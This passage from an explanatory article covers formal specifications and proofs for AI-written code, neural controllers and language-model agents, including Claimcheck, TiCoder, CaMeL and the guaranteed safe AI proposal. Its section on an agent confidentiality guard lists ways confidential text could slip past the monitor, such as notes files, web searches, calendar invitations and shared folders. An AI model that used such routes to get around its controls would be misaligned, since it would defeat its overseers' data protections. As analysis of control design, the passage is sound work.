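| Simpler SPARK encryption routines | the right function | an agent, with human review |
| SPARK lookup table | the right function | a person |
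| SWE-Proof | the bug is fixed | an agent that had seen the fix |

Proofs are therefore spreading fastest for properties that apply to every program. When a property depends on a program's purpose, someone still has to decide what it should be. The 2026 projects mostly have a machine draft the property and a person or another machine review it.

### Aids for checking a specification

Claimcheck, the tool that Amster and colleagues built, translates a specification back into plain English. One language model writes the translation without seeing the original requirement, so it cannot simply repeat it. Another model compares the translation with the requirement. In one test, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list. The translation described a program that removes the last element, and the comparison revealed the mistake. The wrong specification had passed the verifier, as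 had all 182 faulty ones in that part of the benchmark.

The benchmark contains 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement. A single model that sees both texts scored between 79.6 and 84.0 out of 100, averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements. Claimcheck scored between 87.9 and 93.1, a gain of 8.2 to 9.8 points depending on the formal language. Giving the single model the same list of harmless rewordings and typical errors that Claimcheck receives cut this gain by about half.

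Compared with that better-informed model, claimcheck improved mostly by raising fewer false alarms. On statements in Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of the unfaithful ones and the single model caught 95.9%, so a user who mainly fears approving a bad specification might prefer the single model there. The strongest judge that Amster and colleagues tested gained almost nothing from the translation. All the statements were short. No people took part, so it is an open question whether a free translation helps a human reader more than the line-by-line English in the capture-the-flag experiment.

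People may find it easier to judge a concrete example than a general statement. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which has a language model write several versions of a program and looks for an input that makes their outputs differ. Suppose the user wants the elements that two lists share. The user may then have to say whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder drops the versions that keep duplicates. In a small study that used benchmark exercises, the share of AI-written programs that 15 professional developers judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

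The same idea would suit controllers. Suppose one engineer defines docking by the circle of radius 0.5 m and another by the square with sides of 1 m. A solver could return the position (0.45, 0.45), which is inside the square but outside the circle, 0.64 m from the chief. An engineer could then ask the customer whether a craft there has docked, and the customer could answer without being able to read either formula.

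Examples can also reveal a specification that is too weak. Lahiri describes a method that takes a correct input and output, alters the output and checks whether the specification rejects the change. For the sorting program, the input [3, 1, 2] should give [1, 2, 3], but the weak specification also accepts the altered output [1, 2]. This kind of test showed that a specification experts had rated "strong" was incomplete, because an empty list satisfied it.

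Longer programs need something between single examples and a full formula. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that converts code into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, and highlights the lines that may not match the request. The user then answers questions about those lines. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 28.7% to 73.2% of programs were correct before this process and 65.4% to 93.5% were correct after it. Most of the answers came from a language model that played the user and had access to the correct solution, so the intended behavior was always clear. Eight real people also tried the method on eight tasks, and their results fell within the range of the simulated ones. With one model, the system asked about nine questions per ordinary task but 86 per task in quantitative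 finance, which is a lot of work for a reviewer.

A partial specification can also be useful. Lahiri reports that conditions language models wrote for single functions, rather than whole programs, caught one in eight real bugs in a large collection of Java programs. A user can add rules as new failures appear, as long as nobody mistakes a proof of a few rules for a proof that the program is correct.

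### Why controllers are a favourable case

The docking specification has four state variables, and a known law describes how they change. The forbidden states depend only on distance and speed, so an engineer can plot the limit on paper. Each state is a position and a velocity, so if a state is disputed, anyone who knows the mission can say whether a craft should be in it.

The property also stays the same from one controller to the next. A spacecraft must not approach too fast, whatever its cargo and whoever trained its network, so an engineer can write the specification once, have others review it and reuse it. Each bug fix, however, needs a new specification, which is partly why self-written specifications are so often incomplete.

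These advantages are much smaller for a controller like Aurora, because nobody can describe its surroundings with equations and people can disagree about where to set the threshold for "heavy loss". Specifications for controllers also cover only a small part of what users want. They rule out certain disasters and leave the quality of the driving, or of the video stream, to training and tests.

### State, model and "safe" for a language-model agent

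A language-model agent reads text and calls tools, for example to open files, run programs or send messages. Its state includes the conversation so far, every file and account it can change, and arguably the beliefs of the people it deals with. A model of its environment would have to cover how those people respond. There is also no agreed formula for "safe". For example, a rule against deceiving anyone would need a definition of deception that a solver could apply to any email.

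Narrow rules are much easier. Suppose an office agent may read any file but must never send confidential text outside the company. A small program stands between the agent and its tools. It keeps a flag, which it sets when the agent opens a confidential file, and it refuses all external email while the flag is set. Three yes-or-no values are enough for the proof:

- c: the agent's working text contains confidential material;
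- r: the flag is set;
- s: confidential text has left the company.

The variables c, r and s all start as "no", and the system is safe as long as s stays "no". That property is not inductive on its own, because from a state in which c is "yes" but r is still "no", the agent could send the text and s would become "yes". The invariant must also require r to be "yes" whenever c is. Opening a confidential file changes both c and r to "yes" at once. An external email could change s only if c were "yes", but r would then be "yes" too, and the program would refuse to send the email. Every step therefore preserves the invariant.

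This proof covers any action the agent might request at any time, much as the Aurora specification covered almost any response from the internet. It therefore requires no analysis of the language model's internals, and it holds even if an attacker controls what the agent writes. The program acts like the override that Zhu and colleagues placed around a neural controller.

Such a proof is likely to fail because of its environment model. Suppose the agent copies a confidential paragraph into an ordinary notes file and the flag resets overnight. When the agent opens the notes the next morning, c is "yes" and r is "no", a combination that the invariant excludes and that was impossible in the model. The engineer can mark as confidential every file written while the flag is set. But text can also leave through a web search, a calendar invitation or a shared folder, and somebody has to think of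 each of these. The rule also blocks legitimate work, such as reading a confidential contract and writing to the customer's lawyer about it, so users will ask for exceptions.

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich built a more refined version, CaMeL, in 2025. It records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and it checks a policy before every tool call. It completed 77% of the tasks in an agent benchmark, compared with 84% for an agent without protection. Its designers acknowledge that users have to write the policies and keep them up to date. CaMeL can enforce these policies reliably but has no way to check whether they are the right ones.

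### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

The most ambitious plan for using proofs in AI safety is called guaranteed safe AI. Researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Alessandro Abate, whose work on neural proofs came up earlier, set it out in 2024. It has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. These correspond to the environment model, the property and the solver in the proofs about controllers.

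In its strongest form, the proposal needs a specification that excludes particular harms, not one that covers all human values. The world model can include uncertainty rather than predict the world exactly, in which case the proof gives an upper limit on the probability of harm. AI can help build the model and draft the specification, and people can then examine both at leisure, which they cannot do with billions of network weights.

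One version also avoids having to specify a general agent. A powerful AI system would work in isolation to design a controller for a limited task, such as balancing an electricity grid. Nothing but the controller would be released, and it would need a proof that it meets its safety specification. People would have to specify what safety means for the grid, which engineers already do in part, but they wouldn't have to explain how the AI system works internally. In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme along these lines.

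The critics' best argument, made by Andrew Dickson in 2024, is that a proof can only be about a model of the world, and nobody has adequate models for the dangers people fear most from advanced AI. Proving that a new molecule will not harm anyone would require a reliable model of the human body and accurate measurements of the bodies concerned, and proving that an agent will not manipulate voters would require a model of how voters think. Adding uncertainty to the model does not help much, because a model that included all our uncertainty about biology could rule out harm from almost no molecule.

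If people are to check the model, it has to be simple enough for them to understand, and a simple model may leave out the route by which harm occurs. A more detailed model might include that route, but people would then have to rely on other AI systems to judge its accuracy. Amster and colleagues' results offer some hope for statements of one or two lines, but nobody has shown anything comparable for a model of an economy or a cell.

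Since 2024 the verifier has advanced furthest of the three parts. Machines now write proofs that would have taken experts years, and trained models can draft specifications for small, self-contained programs. This progress favours the version of the proposal that deploys only verified controllers, because its hardest remaining work is to model and specify one system at a time. It helps much less with an agent that writes to strangers and browses the internet. Engineers can currently prove that such an agent follows rules about which tools it may use and what data it may send, but not that the people it deals with will come to no harm.
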